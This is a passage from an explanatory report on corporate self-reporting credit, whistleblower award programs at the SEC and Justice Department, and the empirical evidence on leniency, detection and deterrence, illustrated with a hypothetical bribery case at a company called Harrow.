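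In April 2024 the Justice Department's Criminal Division also began a pilot program that offers non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) to individuals who took part in certain corporate crimes. According to the department's *Corporate Enforcement*, they will receive an NPA if they report themselves, cooperate fully, compensate victims and return their gains. The program excludes chief executives, chief financial officers and the organizers of a scheme, so it wouldn't help the sales manager and might not help the head of finance. It could help an assistant who drafted the fake contract, and the executives would know that she could report the crime and seek an NPA.

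Under a three-year pilot that the division started in March 2023, a company could get a lower fine if it took back or withheld wrongdoers' pay. This gives shareholders a reason to pursue the wrongdoers, but it also gives executives who might lose pay another reason to keep the matter quiet.

### Four ways to earn an award

Several US agencies pay people who report corporate misconduct. The programs differ mainly in what a tip has to achieve before anyone gets paid.

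| Program | What the tip must lead to | Award |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Sanctions of more than $1 million | 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects |
| Criminal Division | Forfeiture of more than $1 million, net | Up to 30% of the first $100 million and 5% of the next $400 million |
| Antitrust Division | A criminal penalty of at least $1 million | 15% to 30% of the penalty |
| Fraud Division | Criminal charges | $10,000 to $30,000 |

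The SEC's program, the oldest of the four, dates from a 2010 law. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than $60 million in awards to 48 people that year and about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. A whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, before the agency asks about the subject, with information from their own knowledge or analysis. If the largest possible award is $5 million or less and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC presumes that they should get the full 30%. In fiscal year 2025, it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower waited too long, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

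SEC whistleblower awards have fallen sharply from $600 million in fiscal 2023. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Wang's (2026) *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* reports that the SEC had awarded more than $88 million by August, nearly 90% of it to three people. Wang's title is misleading, because the mean award was more than $3 million, up from $1.25 million the year before. But most recipients got less than $500,000, which may not make up for a lost career.

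**The Criminal Division's program** began in August 2024 and covers foreign bribery, health care fraud, customs fraud and sanctions violations, among other crimes. Awards are entirely at the Justice Department's discretion, according to Mondaq, but a Department fact sheet describes a presumption in favor of the full 30% for the first $10 million forfeited. If Harrow forfeited its $4 million profit and no victims had a claim on the money, an accounts clerk who reported the bribe could receive $1.2 million.

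Harrow's auditor probably couldn't claim an award, because DOJ's whistleblower program generally excludes people who learned of a crime through their work in compliance or internal audit, according to LexBlog. Foley (2025) adds that the program excludes privileged information and anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime. Until July 30, 2026, it also excluded people who could have claimed an award from another agency, but now it excludes them only if they have received one. Sidley therefore expects whistleblowers' lawyers to report to several agencies at once (*DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on "Other Program" Claimants*, 2026).

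The program produced little in its first two years. At the end of July 2026, the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* still listed the forms for claiming an award as "available soon."

The Antitrust Division's whistleblower program started in July 2025 and paid its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout* explains that the tip led to a deferred prosecution agreement with EBLOCK, an online used-car auction company that had bought a business involved in rigging bids. EBLOCK's fine was $3.28 million, so the whistleblower got about 30%, the top of the program's range. The crime must affect the Postal Service, but using the mail is enough, according to Sidley. Mondaq reports that a division official has described "a frenzy of people coming forward."

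**The Fraud Division.** On October 20, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced much smaller awards that it pays when prosecutors bring charges, without waiting for the case to end. They cover health care fraud and fraud on certain government programs, so Harrow's clerk couldn't claim one. A clinic's billing assistant could, and she could still claim a larger award later. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) excludes anyone who actively participated in the fraud.

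### A race with a 120-day limit

A company's report ordinarily doesn't count as voluntary if prosecutors already know about the misconduct. Whistleblower awards would make that rule harsh, since a company could start investigating an employee's complaint and still lose its declination because the employee had also told prosecutors.

The CEP therefore makes an exception for a company when a whistleblower reports both internally and to the Justice Department. The company can still earn a declination if it reports to the Department "as soon as reasonably practicable but no later than 120 days" after the internal report, as Cleary Gottlieb quotes the policy. The 2025 version had only the 120-day limit. The company must also meet the other conditions and, according to the Department, report before the Department contacts it.

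Employees who report internally first also have a deadline under the Criminal Division's program. They must give the Department the same information within 120 days to remain eligible for an award on that basis, according to Constantine Cannon.

Suppose an accounts clerk calls Harrow's hotline about the consultant on day 0.

- **Day 20:** Harrow's lawyers confirm that the consultant has no office or staff.
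- **Day 45:** The clerk, who has heard nothing, sends her information to the Criminal Division.
- **Day 75:** The lawyers trace the money to a foreign official.
- **Day 80:** Harrow reports the bribe.

Harrow can still earn a declination, and the clerk can still earn an award, even though she reached prosecutors five weeks before Harrow did. The outcome changes if either acts differently or if prosecutors move faster.

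| Change to the timeline | Harrow | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors call Harrow on day 60 | Probably a near miss | Eligible |
| The clerk never calls the hotline and goes straight to prosecutors | Probably a near miss | Eligible |
| Harrow reports on day 130 | Probably a near miss | Eligible |
| The clerk waits until day 130, after Harrow has reported | Eligible | Too late |

Harrow needs to report before prosecutors first call, and it doesn't know whether or when the clerk has contacted them. It also can't safely wait the full 120 days, because prosecutors might decide that it could reasonably have reported on day 20, when it knew the consultant was fake, or soon after day 75. Extreme Networks took about six months after its first internal whistleblower report, so it would have missed even the 120-day limit.

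The exception makes it less risky to investigate before reporting. In the earlier example, Harrow had to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the chance that someone would expose the bribe while it investigated. A tip from the clerk no longer ruins Harrow's chance of credit, as long as prosecutors don't act on it quickly. But the 2025 text refers to a whistleblower's submission to the Department, so Harrow may have no protection if the clerk tells only the SEC and the SEC tells prosecutors.

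### Do awards make companies look?

Awards should make it harder to keep a crime secret. In health care, whistleblowers can often sue for a share of the government's recovery. In a 2010 study of large American corporate frauds, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees brought 41% of cases to light in health care and 14% in other industries. Other differences between the industries may explain some of the gap.

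A higher chance of exposure makes confession more attractive to a company that already knows about a crime. Its effect on a company that hasn't looked for one depends on who else knows. The table uses Harrow's earlier figures and excludes civil claims and audit costs.

| Chance of discovery | Never look | Find and conceal | Find and disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No awards: 10% without an audit, 30% after one | $1.4m | $4.2m | $4m |
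| Awards raise only the chance after an audit, to 50% | $1.4m | $7m | $4m |
| Awards raise the chances to 30% and 50% | $4.2m | $7m | $4m |

In the second row, only people who learned of the bribe from the audit could report it. Harrow now has a much stronger reason to disclose what it finds, but no more reason to audit. In the third row, a clerk or an assistant knows about the bribe whether or not there is an audit, and auditing becomes slightly cheaper than not auditing. That small advantage disappears if the $10 million in other claims from the previous section is included, because disclosure would then cost $14 million and never auditing only $7.2 million.

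Awards therefore encourage audits most when ordinary employees can see the crime. They have much less effect for something like the ethanol at Coors, which nobody knew about until the company measured it. This also helps justify the exclusion of auditors and compliance staff. The government loses some well-informed tips, but a company can order an audit without creating new potential claimants.

### What happens to internal reports

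The usual objection to whistleblower awards is that employees will stop reporting problems to their employers. A company can't fix a problem it hasn't heard about, and if the clerk doesn't report through the hotline, Harrow also loses the 120-day exception.

The programs try to prevent this. The SEC may raise an award if the whistleblower used the company's reporting system and lower it if they interfered with that system, though it made no such reduction in fiscal 2025. In its annual reports from around 2020, the SEC said at least three-quarters of the insiders who received awards had raised their concerns within the company first. That is reassuring, but the figure covers only people who won awards, under rules that favor internal reporting. It can't show how many employees would have kept their concerns inside the company without the prospect of an award.

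Another legal rule gives employees a reason to report outside the company. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protections against retaliation cover only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager may have to rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has weaker remedies.

Companies lose something valuable if employees stop using the internal hotline. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied records from a large hotline provider and found that companies whose employues used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The hotline may not explain all of the difference, because employees at better-run companies may be more willing to speak up. But the result is evidence against the common assumption that frequent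 hotline reports are a sign of a corrupt company.

Managers might also respond to awards by writing less down. If any audit report could be worth $1.2 million to whoever reads it, a cautious executive may prefer a phone call, or have lawyers run the audit so that privilege covers its conclusions. A clerk could still report invoices she had handled herself, but the people who approve consultants in other regions might not learn what to look for. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because reports that were never written can't be counted.

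### Britain moves toward paying

British authorities have been much more skeptical of awards. In 2014 the financial regulators advised against them, saying there was no evidence that awards would bring in more or better information. That view has weakened. The Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. In November 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, introduced awards of 15% to 30% of the extra tax it collects, for tips that bring in at least £1.5 million. As head of the SFO, Nick Ephgrave also argued for paying whistleblowers.

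Paying whistleblowers might do more to encourage companies to self-report to the SFO than another increase in the DPA discount, which the law already limits. Harrow had little financial reason to report in Britain unless it thought the SFO would probably find out. The SFO would be more likely to find out if an employee could receive a share of the penalty for reporting the offense.

### Protections for staff at AI companies

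An engineer at an AI company who reports fraud or sanctions violations can use the same programs as anyone else. But a test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon may not be evidence of any offense, and many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by forbidding developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who reported. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage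 the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who came across a dangerous test result might not qualify.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would cover a wider group of workers, including contractors, and protect reports of serious dangers as well as of legal violations. British employment law already protects workers in any industry who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that speaking up is in the public interest.

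Employment contracts can discourage whistleblowing even where the law protects it. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally deterred staff from going to regulators and required them to give up their right to awards. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures, and it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements.

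None of these AI protections comes with an award. The SEC could pay an engineer whose tip showed that a company had lied to investors about a dangerous model, but not one who reported only that the model was dangerous.

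## Evidence on whether credit increases detection and reporting

The Harrow examples use invented figures, and real companies may not respond to credit as the arithmetic suggests. Credit could have three separate effects:

- companies report more of the offenses they already know about
- companies search harder for offenses they don't know about
- people commit fewer offenses.

One of these effects can happen without the others, and a company may even report more while searching less. Suppose a better discount persuades Harrow to report its bribe, and the board then cuts the audit budget because the last audit cost the company $4 million.

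### Why the effects are hard to measure

Nobody knows how many companies pay bribes, so nobody can say what share of them report it. If 10 companies report bribes one year and 20 the next, companies may have become more willing to report, auditors may have become better at finding bribes, or bribery may have doubled.

Companies also choose whether to disclose. Those that do may be better managed than the rest, or may have committed worse offenses that they expect to come out anyway. A simple comparison of the two groups can't separate the effect of disclosing from the effect of whatever led some companies to disclose.

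Governments also tend to change the reward and the threat together. When the Justice Department launched its bribery pilot in April 2016, it also announced 10 more prosecutors for the unit that handles these cases, and either change could have produced more disclosures. The effects of recent policies are even harder to separate. Andrews and colleagues describe a new whistleblower program in August 2024, an executive order pausing foreign bribery enforcement in February 2025, a promise of declination that May, and new guidelines in June on which bribery cases to pursue. The whistleblower awards and the promise should have encouraged disclosure, while the pause should have discouraged it.

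A convincing study would compare similar companies whose access to credit depended on something outside their control, such as whether a policy reached their region early or late. It would count the audits each company ran as well as the offenses it reported. It would also measure misconduct independently of what companies report, for example through random inspections. None of the studies below does all of this.

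### The EPA's Audit Policy

The EPA has offered credit for self-policing under its Audit Policy since 1995, and thousands of companies have used it. The policy reduces only the part of a civil penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by delaying compliance. According to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the company must also correct the violation within 60 days.

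The penalty reduction is larger for violations found through systematic auditing, so the policy rewards companies for looking for violations as well as for disclosing them. A count of company audits before and after 1995 could show whether companies responded, but the main studies examine disclosures instead.

The Society of Environmental Journalists reports that the number of companies that disclosed their own offenses each year rose until 2002, dropped substantially in 2003, peaked in 2005 and then fell for two years. The discount didn't rise and fall with that number, so something else must have caused much of the variation.

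Enforcement may be one reason facilities disclose. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that a facility was more likely to use the policy if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against it, or if it had immunity from prosecution for what it disclosed. Both results fit the theory, since enforcement makes it riskier to stay silent and immunity reduces the penalty for disclosing. But regulators tend to inspect facilities where they expect violations, and those facilities may have more to disclose. It is also unclear from the results whether an inspection made managers search for violations or only made them admit to ones they knew about.

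*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compares all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that regulators caught in the same period.

The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. Regulators catch many companies by inspecting them, so the companies in the second group had probably been inspected more than most. Even if inspections prompt disclosure, the companies that disclosed might not have been inspected more than this group.

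The same study found that companies were more likely to use the policy to disclose reporting violations, such as failing to file required information, than more serious violations involving emissions or permits. A rise in disclosures might therefore include many late filings but very few pollution violations.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined what happened after companies disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. The companies complied better with the rules and improved their environmental performance, and regulators shifted enforcement away from them.

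Better compliance records alone would prove little, because inspectors find fewer violations at places they visit less. But in an earlier version of the paper, Toffel and Short also found a decline in abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, and fewer inspections would explain that decline less easily. It occurred at facilities with clean past records. They found no such improvement at facilities with a history of problems, which regulators would most like to change. Some of the companies that improved may have decided to do so before they disclosed anything.

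Moving inspectors away from companies that disclose could also backfire if, as Pfaff and Sanchirico feared, companies confess to minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones. Companies mostly disclosed minor violations and received less scrutiny afterwards, though this does not prove that they planned it. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes later research in which Short found that promises of self-policing led to better compliance only under certain conditions. Close monitoring by regulators worked better than threats, which is a reason to keep inspecting companies after they confess.

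### Cartels and the timing of cases

Researchers can't observe undetected price-fixing either, but Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, drew inferences about undetected cartels from the timing of the cases prosecutors brought. He used every US cartel case over a 20-year span that included 1993, when the Antitrust Division substantially revised its leniency policy.

Suppose there are 100 cartels, 10 new ones form each year, and each lasts until the government discovers it. If the government discovers 10% of them a year, it finds 10, and the total stays at 100. If leniency then raises the discovery rate to 20%, the government finds 20 cartels in the first year, which leaves fewer to find later. If 10 new cartels still form each year, the total eventually settles at 50 and discoveries return to 10 a year. If leniency also deters some cartels, so that only 6 form each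 year, discoveries eventually settle at 6 a year.

An early jump in cartel discoveries suggests that leniency exposed more cartels, and a later fall below the original level suggests that fewer were forming. Miller found this pattern after 1993 and concluded that it was consistent with both better detection and more deterrence.

His conclusion depends on the model and on the assumption that nothing else changed cartels' behavior at about the same time. Fines for price-fixing also rose sharply in the 1990s. Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996.

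Harrington (2012) surveyed the theoretical work and concluded that leniency programs generally make collusion more difficult. In a later paper, he pointed out that if leniency deterred cartels, the number of applications and cases should start falling, but he knew of no country where this had happened. He saw no obvious trend in the US caseload either. That is hard to reconcile with Miller's result, although a caseload can stay steady for other reasons, such as prosecutors investigating more industries.

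### Cartels in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can see every cartel, including those that nobody reports. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play the managers of competing firms for real money.

The participants played in pairs over many rounds, and each chose a price from 0 to 12. Each earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. But a player could earn 296 by charging 7 while the other charged 9, which left the other with 20. Before choosing prices, the two could agree to discuss them, which counted as forming a cartel. The discussion produced a suggested price that neither player had to follow.

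The researchers assigned each session one of four sets of rules. Under one, cartels were legal. Under the others, an undiscovered cartel had a 10% chance of detection each round, and each member then paid a fine of 200. Members could also report the cartel themselves:

- With fines only, a player who reported still paid the full fine.
- With leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing.
- With rewards, a player who reported alone paid nothing and received the other player's fine.

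If both players reported under leniency or rewards, each paid half the fine.

| | Cartels legal | Fines only | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pair not in a cartel formed one, per round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Share of pairs in a cartel, per round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance that a member reported the cartel, per round | Not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |

Leniency made cartel members much more likely to report, and it cut the share of pairs in a cartel by more than half. Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly 5 reported cartels per 100 pairs in each round with fines only, 13 with leniency and 22 with rewards, so an agency that saw only the reports might have thought price-fixing was spreading. Rewards brought in still more reports without a significant further drop in cartels. Players who formed cartels when rewards were offered were mostly trying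 to collect the reward at their partner's expense.

With fines only, there were fewer cartels than when cartels were legal, but average prices were higher. When one member undercut the agreed price, the other reported the cartel 29% of the time, apparently accepting a fine to punish the cheating. The threat of being reported helped the remaining cartels keep prices high. Leniency brought average prices back down, but not below their level when cartels were legal. Only rewards brought them down to the competitive level.

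In another experiment, Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) also found that leniency reduced the number of cartels. The cartels that did form were less successful at raising prices and broke up sooner, whereas Bigoni and colleagues found that surviving cartels became more stable. Among other differences in design, Hinloopen and Soetevent put players in groups of three and didn't let them report a cartel before the others saw their prices.

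A later experiment helps explain why leniency deters cartels. In Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues' *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (2014), a high fine strongly deterred cartels under leniency even when the authorities had no chance of detecting them without a report. Players feared that their partners would report them.

That fear depends on having a partner in the offense. Harrow has no rival company that might confess to its bribe first, although an employee hoping for a whistleblower award could have a similar effect. Students playing for about 25 euros may also behave differently from executives who could go to prison. Since players knew about every cartel they had joined, the experiments can't show whether leniency would make a company look for an offense it didn't know about.

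### Does the SEC reward cooperation?

Studies of US securities cases mostly examine whether regulators deliver the credit they promise, rather than whether companies respond to it. But companies are unlikely to respond for long if regulators don't deliver the credit.

In its 2001 Seaboard Report, the SEC set out how it would reward companies for policing themselves, reporting violations, fixing problems and cooperating. *SEC Enforcement* (Files, 2011) studied companies that had restated their accounts, meaning they had corrected published figures. Companies that began their own independent investigation were more likely to face an SEC action, but paid smaller penalties if they did. Companies that disclosed quickly were less likely to face an action and paid less. Announcing a restatement in the headline of a press release made an action more likely.

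The higher chance of an SEC action could be a knowledge penalty, since an internal investigation gives the SEC much of the evidence for its case. But companies may be more likely to hire investigators when the misconduct looks serious, and the SEC would probably have acted in those cases anyway. The data can't fully separate these explanations.

*The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation* (Files, Martin and Rasmussen, 2012) examined 1,059 SEC and Justice Department actions between 1978 and 2011. It counted a company as cooperative if the government's documents gave it credit for cooperating. Cooperative companies had an 87.5% chance of being among those charged, compared with 75.7% for the others, but their penalties were 34.7% lower. Together, the two effects cut a company's expected penalty by about a quarter.

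That estimate leaves out the cases that matter most to a company deciding whether to come forward, because every case in the study ended in an action against someone. If cooperation sometimes persuaded the government to drop a matter, the study missed the largest benefit of cooperating. It also missed companies that kept quiet and never got caught. The published version, *Regulator-Cited Cooperation Credit and Firm Value* (Rasmussen, Files and Martin, 2018), covers 1,162 actions and reports that the best predictors of credit were fixing the problem and self-reporting it.

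*On the SEC’s 2010 Enforcement Cooperation Program* (Leone, Li and Liu, 2020) examined how companies behaved. In 2010 the SEC launched a cooperation program and wrote the program's policies into its enforcement manual. The study covered restatements that reduced a company's reported income, and scored each company on four actions: investigating itself, disclosing quickly, disclosing prominently and replacing executives.

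From 2002 to 2010, each extra point on this score was associated with a 4.2% higher chance of an SEC action and $2.04 million more in penalties. From 2011 to 2014, each extra point was associated with a 4.6% lower chance of an action and $2.55 million less in penalties. Among companies that investigated themselves, the SEC still treated those that didn't share their findings more harshly after 2010.

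The earlier result doesn't necessarily contradict Files, who studied much of the same period and found lower penalties for companies that investigated themselves. The two studies measured different things. Files looked at the size of the penalty for companies that the SEC sanctioned, while Leone and colleagues combined investigation with three other actions.

After the SEC improved the credit it offered, companies in the study were more likely to replace executives but conducted fewer independent investigations. The number of investigations is the closest measure in any of these studies of how much companies search for offenses, and it suggests they searched less. Leone and colleagues think companies may have adapted to what the SEC was rewarding.

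The finding has two important limits. Companies in the study already knew that their accounts were wrong, so their investigations resembled Harrow's follow-up on its auditor's note more than the audit that produced the note. The change may also have come from the SEC's whistleblower program, which was created by a 2010 law, rather than from the new credit.

Another study raises doubts about whether tougher enforcement brings companies forward. Pfarrer and colleagues followed more than 2,500 public companies for eight years, during which 170 voluntarily restated their earnings. Companies were more likely to restate voluntarily in response to social pressure from others in their industry and less likely in response to formal sanctions, which contrasts with Short and Toffel's finding about environmental enforcement. One possible reason is that a polluter expects the inspector to come back, while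 a company that sees a competitor punished over its accounts may only learn how expensive it is to admit a mistake.

### Do companies that disclose bribery pay less?

Some lawyers have argued that disclosing foreign bribery brings companies no benefit. Much of the evidence comes from two studies. Bruce Hinchey found that, in cases from 2002 to 2009, companies that disclosed paid slightly more in penalties per dollar of bribe. *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (Choi and Davis, 2014) studied cases from 2004 to 2011. A draft that adjusted for the size of the company and the bribe found slightly lower penalties for companies that disclosed, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Davis told a reporter that he and Choi couldn't rule out "some form of leniency" (JD Supra, *NYU Paper on FCPA Enforcement*).

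Global Anticorruption Blog's *Do Companies Benefit from Self-Disclosing FCPA Violations?* (2014) argues that neither study shows whether self-disclosure benefits companies, because companies may be more likely to disclose their worst bribes. Similarly, the higher death rate among people who go to the hospital doesn't show that hospitals are dangerous.

The cases missing from the public record are an even bigger problem. Suppose 10 companies disclose bribes. Prosecutors privately close eight of the cases and fine the two worst offenders $20 million each. Another 10 companies stay silent, and prosecutors catch five and fine them $15 million each. The public record shows an average fine of $20 million after disclosure and $15 million after silence. But the average across all 10 companies in each group is $4 million for those that disclosed and $7.5 million for those that didn't, so disclosure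 was the better choice. If prosecutors had caught only one of the silent companies, that group's average would have been $1.5 million and silence would have been the better choice, but the public record would show the same average fines.

Even a study with good data on company and bribe size would miss other reasons for differences in fines. The US Department of Justice's *Transparency in Criminal Division Enforcement* explains that prosecutors began calculating the engineering company ABB's fine three-quarters of the way up the Sentencing Guidelines range because of its criminal record. They began near the bottom for the commodities trader Trafigura, which had only one old conviction. Trafigura got 10% off because it had been slow to cooperate, while the software company SAP got 40%. None of these companies had voluntarily disclosed its offense.

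Prosecutors now publish more of these details, along with many of their declinations, so researchers could do better studies today. But the studies of penalties cited here all use cases from before the CEP, and nobody knows yet how it has affected companies' behavior.

### What the official counts show

The Justice Department published the first declinations under its bribery pilot, for Akamai and Nortek, in June 2016. By the end of 2025 it had published roughly 20 in foreign bribery cases, and never more than five in a year. It announced three under the CEP from March to July 2026, but that policy also covers many other crimes, so the figures aren't comparable.

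As Balt's case showed, a declination is also weak evidence of how companies responded to the policy in force when prosecutors announced the declination. A policy that attracted many disclosures this year might not produce many declinations until 2028 or later. And if prosecutors became stricter about who qualifies, the number of declinations could fall while disclosures rose.

Counts of disclosures would be more useful, but the department has released few. In November 2016 Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Criminal Division, said the pilot had increased disclosures (Jaeger 2016). A year later Rod Rosenstein, then Deputy Attorney General, said the department's bribery unit had received 30 voluntary disclosures in the pilot's 18 months, up from 18 in the 18 months before.

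That is an increase of two-thirds, but the numbers are small. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, two periods would still differ by this much about one time in nine. The department had also added prosecutors. Nobody knows how many of the 30 companies had searched for the bribes they reported.

British figures are even harder to interpret. According to BCL Solicitors' *SFO Announces Deferred Prosecution Agreement With Ultra Electronics* (2026), the SFO signed 12 DPAs between 2014 and July 2021, then none until its agreement with Ultra in May 2026. (HSF Kramer's total is one higher.) Some lawyers suspect that companies have stopped reporting and are waiting to see whether the SFO has the resources to catch them.

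They may be right, but DPAs are a poor measure of self-reports. Rolls-Royce got one without reporting itself first. Ultra reported in 2018, so its agreement reflects a decision made eight years earlier. The gap could also mean that the SFO was slow, that it opened fewer cases, or that companies refused its terms after seeing prosecutions of individuals collapse. Settling the question would require the SFO to publish how many companies report themselves each year, what they report and how they found it.

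### More confessions, but not clearly more searching

The evidence best supports the claim that credit gets companies to report offenses they already know about. Immunity was associated with more environmental disclosures, and leniency greatly increased reporting in laboratory experiments and probably did so in real cartel cases. The evidence for bribery and fraud is much weaker and consists mainly of signs that regulators do reduce penalties.

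There is also some evidence that credit reduces misconduct, but it comes mostly from cartels, whose members have to worry that another member will report them. Toxic releases fell after companies disclosed environmental violations, but only at facilities that already had good records.

Hardly anyone has tested whether credit makes companies search for their own offenses. The SEC study found fewer investigations after credit improved. The EPA's extra discount for auditing shows that a government can reward searching, but not that companies search more as a result. There is no good evidence that the prospect of a declination would persuade Harrow's board to check another two hundred consultants.

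## Whether leniency weakens deterrence

Credit could increase both confessions and crime if companies that expect leniency try less hard to prevent offenses. In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) describes the American system as "more carrots than sticks." Critics like him argue that credit reduces the penalties companies expect for crime, that companies buy compliance programs for show, and that prosecutors keep settling with companies that offend again.

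### Does credit make crime cheaper?

Under a declination, Harrow gives up its $4 million profit but pays no fine, so a company that always confessed would roughly break even on its crimes. However, a company can keep quiet while it thinks it is unlikely to be caught and confess only if that risk grows.

Suppose an executive at Harrow is deciding whether to approve the bribe. There is a 90% chance that nobody will ask questions afterwards, and then outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the bribe. There is a 10% chance of a warning sign, such as a clerk querying the invoices, and then the chance of discovery is 80%. As before, getting caught costs $14 million and a declination costs $4 million.

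| Policy | Expected cost if no warning sign appears | Expected cost if one does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for disclosure | 90% × 5% × $14m = $0.63m | 10% × 80% × $14m = $1.12m | $1.75m |
| Declination available | $0.63m | 10% × $4m = $0.40m | $1.03m |
| Declination available, and silence costs $30m if caught | 90% × 5% × $30m = $1.35m | $0.40m | $1.75m |

The critics are right that credit alone makes the bribe cheaper, in this case by about 40%. But the government can restore the original cost by raising the penalty for companies that stay silent. On the earlier figures, prosecutors could do this by refusing discounts to companies they catch, because Harrow would then pay between $24 million and $44 million. Instead, they offer up to half off the fine to companies that cooperate only after getting caught.

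The bribe is profitable on average under all three policies, because it earns $4 million and costs at most $1.75 million. Coffee argues more broadly that penalties are too small given the chance of getting caught. He cites the bank Standard Chartered, which by his account gained about $7 billion from illegal Iranian business and paid $674 million. If the chance of detection had been 25%, canceling the gain would have required a $28 billion penalty, which Coffee thinks would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank.

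Coffee also points out that share prices rarely fall when the government announces a large fine. Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on the day of its $5 billion penalty in 2019. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors usually learn of a scandal long before the fine, and Coffee acknowledges that the share price often falls when they do.

To make large penalties possible without bankruptcies, Coffee proposes an "equity fine," which a company pays in new shares. A company worth $20 billion might give a victims' fund 20% of its stock, worth $4 billion. Existing shareholders would lose value, but the company would keep the cash it needs to pay staff and creditors. No American legislature has adopted the idea.

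Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026) warns that large defense companies could treat a £10 million penalty as a cost of doing business. Ultra didn't profit from the crime because its main contract lost money, but another company might expect to profit.

### Who goes to prison?

Defenders of credit reply that individuals commit the crimes, and that declining to charge a company doesn't protect them from prosecution. In February 2026 a jury convicted Charles Hunter Hobson, a former vice president of Corsa Coal, of foreign bribery, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights Summer 2026* (2026). Prosecutors had declined to charge Corsa in 2023, after it reported the bribes.

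But Coffee thinks companies too often hand over a junior employee to save themselves. His example is Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022 of misleading regulators about the 737 MAX. Coffee would offer a DPA only to a company that had reported itself or identified a senior official who was involved. An independent law firm acceptable to both prosecutors and the company's audit committee would investigate.

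That would make it harder to scapegoat junior staff, but it could also punish a company for telling the truth. If Harrow's sales manager really acted alone, Harrow would have no senior official to name and couldn't get a DPA unless it had reported the bribe itself.

### Programs bought for show

Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, compares a compliance program to insurance. Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Laufer argues that compliance can work in the same way:

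1. Prosecutors treat a company more leniently if it has a program.
2. The company spends just enough on the program to make any crime look like the act of a "wayward" employee.
3. With less to lose, its senior managers take less care, and some "wink" at offenses that bring in money.
4. Employees still have to meet demanding targets, so they commit more crimes.

Harrow could buy an online ethics course for a few thousand dollars and keep the bonus scheme that tempted its sales manager. The course might impress a prosecutor, but it wouldn't have exposed the fake consultant.

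In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec argues that courts and regulators struggle to tell a working compliance program from an imitation, especially after a crime. Dishonest companies can therefore protect themselves with a cheap imitation. Honest companies also waste money, because they have to add whatever procedures their competitors have or risk looking negligent. She found little evidence that programs reduce misconduct, though she accepts that most managers are probably sincere.

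Coffee exaggerates when he calls the sentencing credit for compliance programs "virtually automatic." Only 11 organizations received it in three decades of federal sentencing. He also cites estimates that a program can reduce a fine by up to 95%, but under the Guidelines a program alone reduces the minimum fine by at most 60%. For a 95% reduction, a company must also cooperate fully and accept responsibility. Laufer and Krawiec's argument applies better to charging decisions, where prosecutors have more discretion and publish less of their reasoning.

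Laufer suggested that prosecutors either stop rewarding programs and leave the question to judges, or agree on specific criteria for whether a program works. The Justice Department now publishes questions for prosecutors, but they still don't amount to a test that an outsider could check.

A simpler answer is to give more credit for disclosure and less for compliance programs. A company can fake a training record, but it is much harder to fake the discovery of a real bribe, with names and bank records. Coffee himself favors this approach. He would consider full immunity for a company that turns itself in and identifies the culprits, so he objects only to credit that is easy to earn. But this approach would not reward a company that searches honestly and finds nothing.

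### Companies that settle again and again

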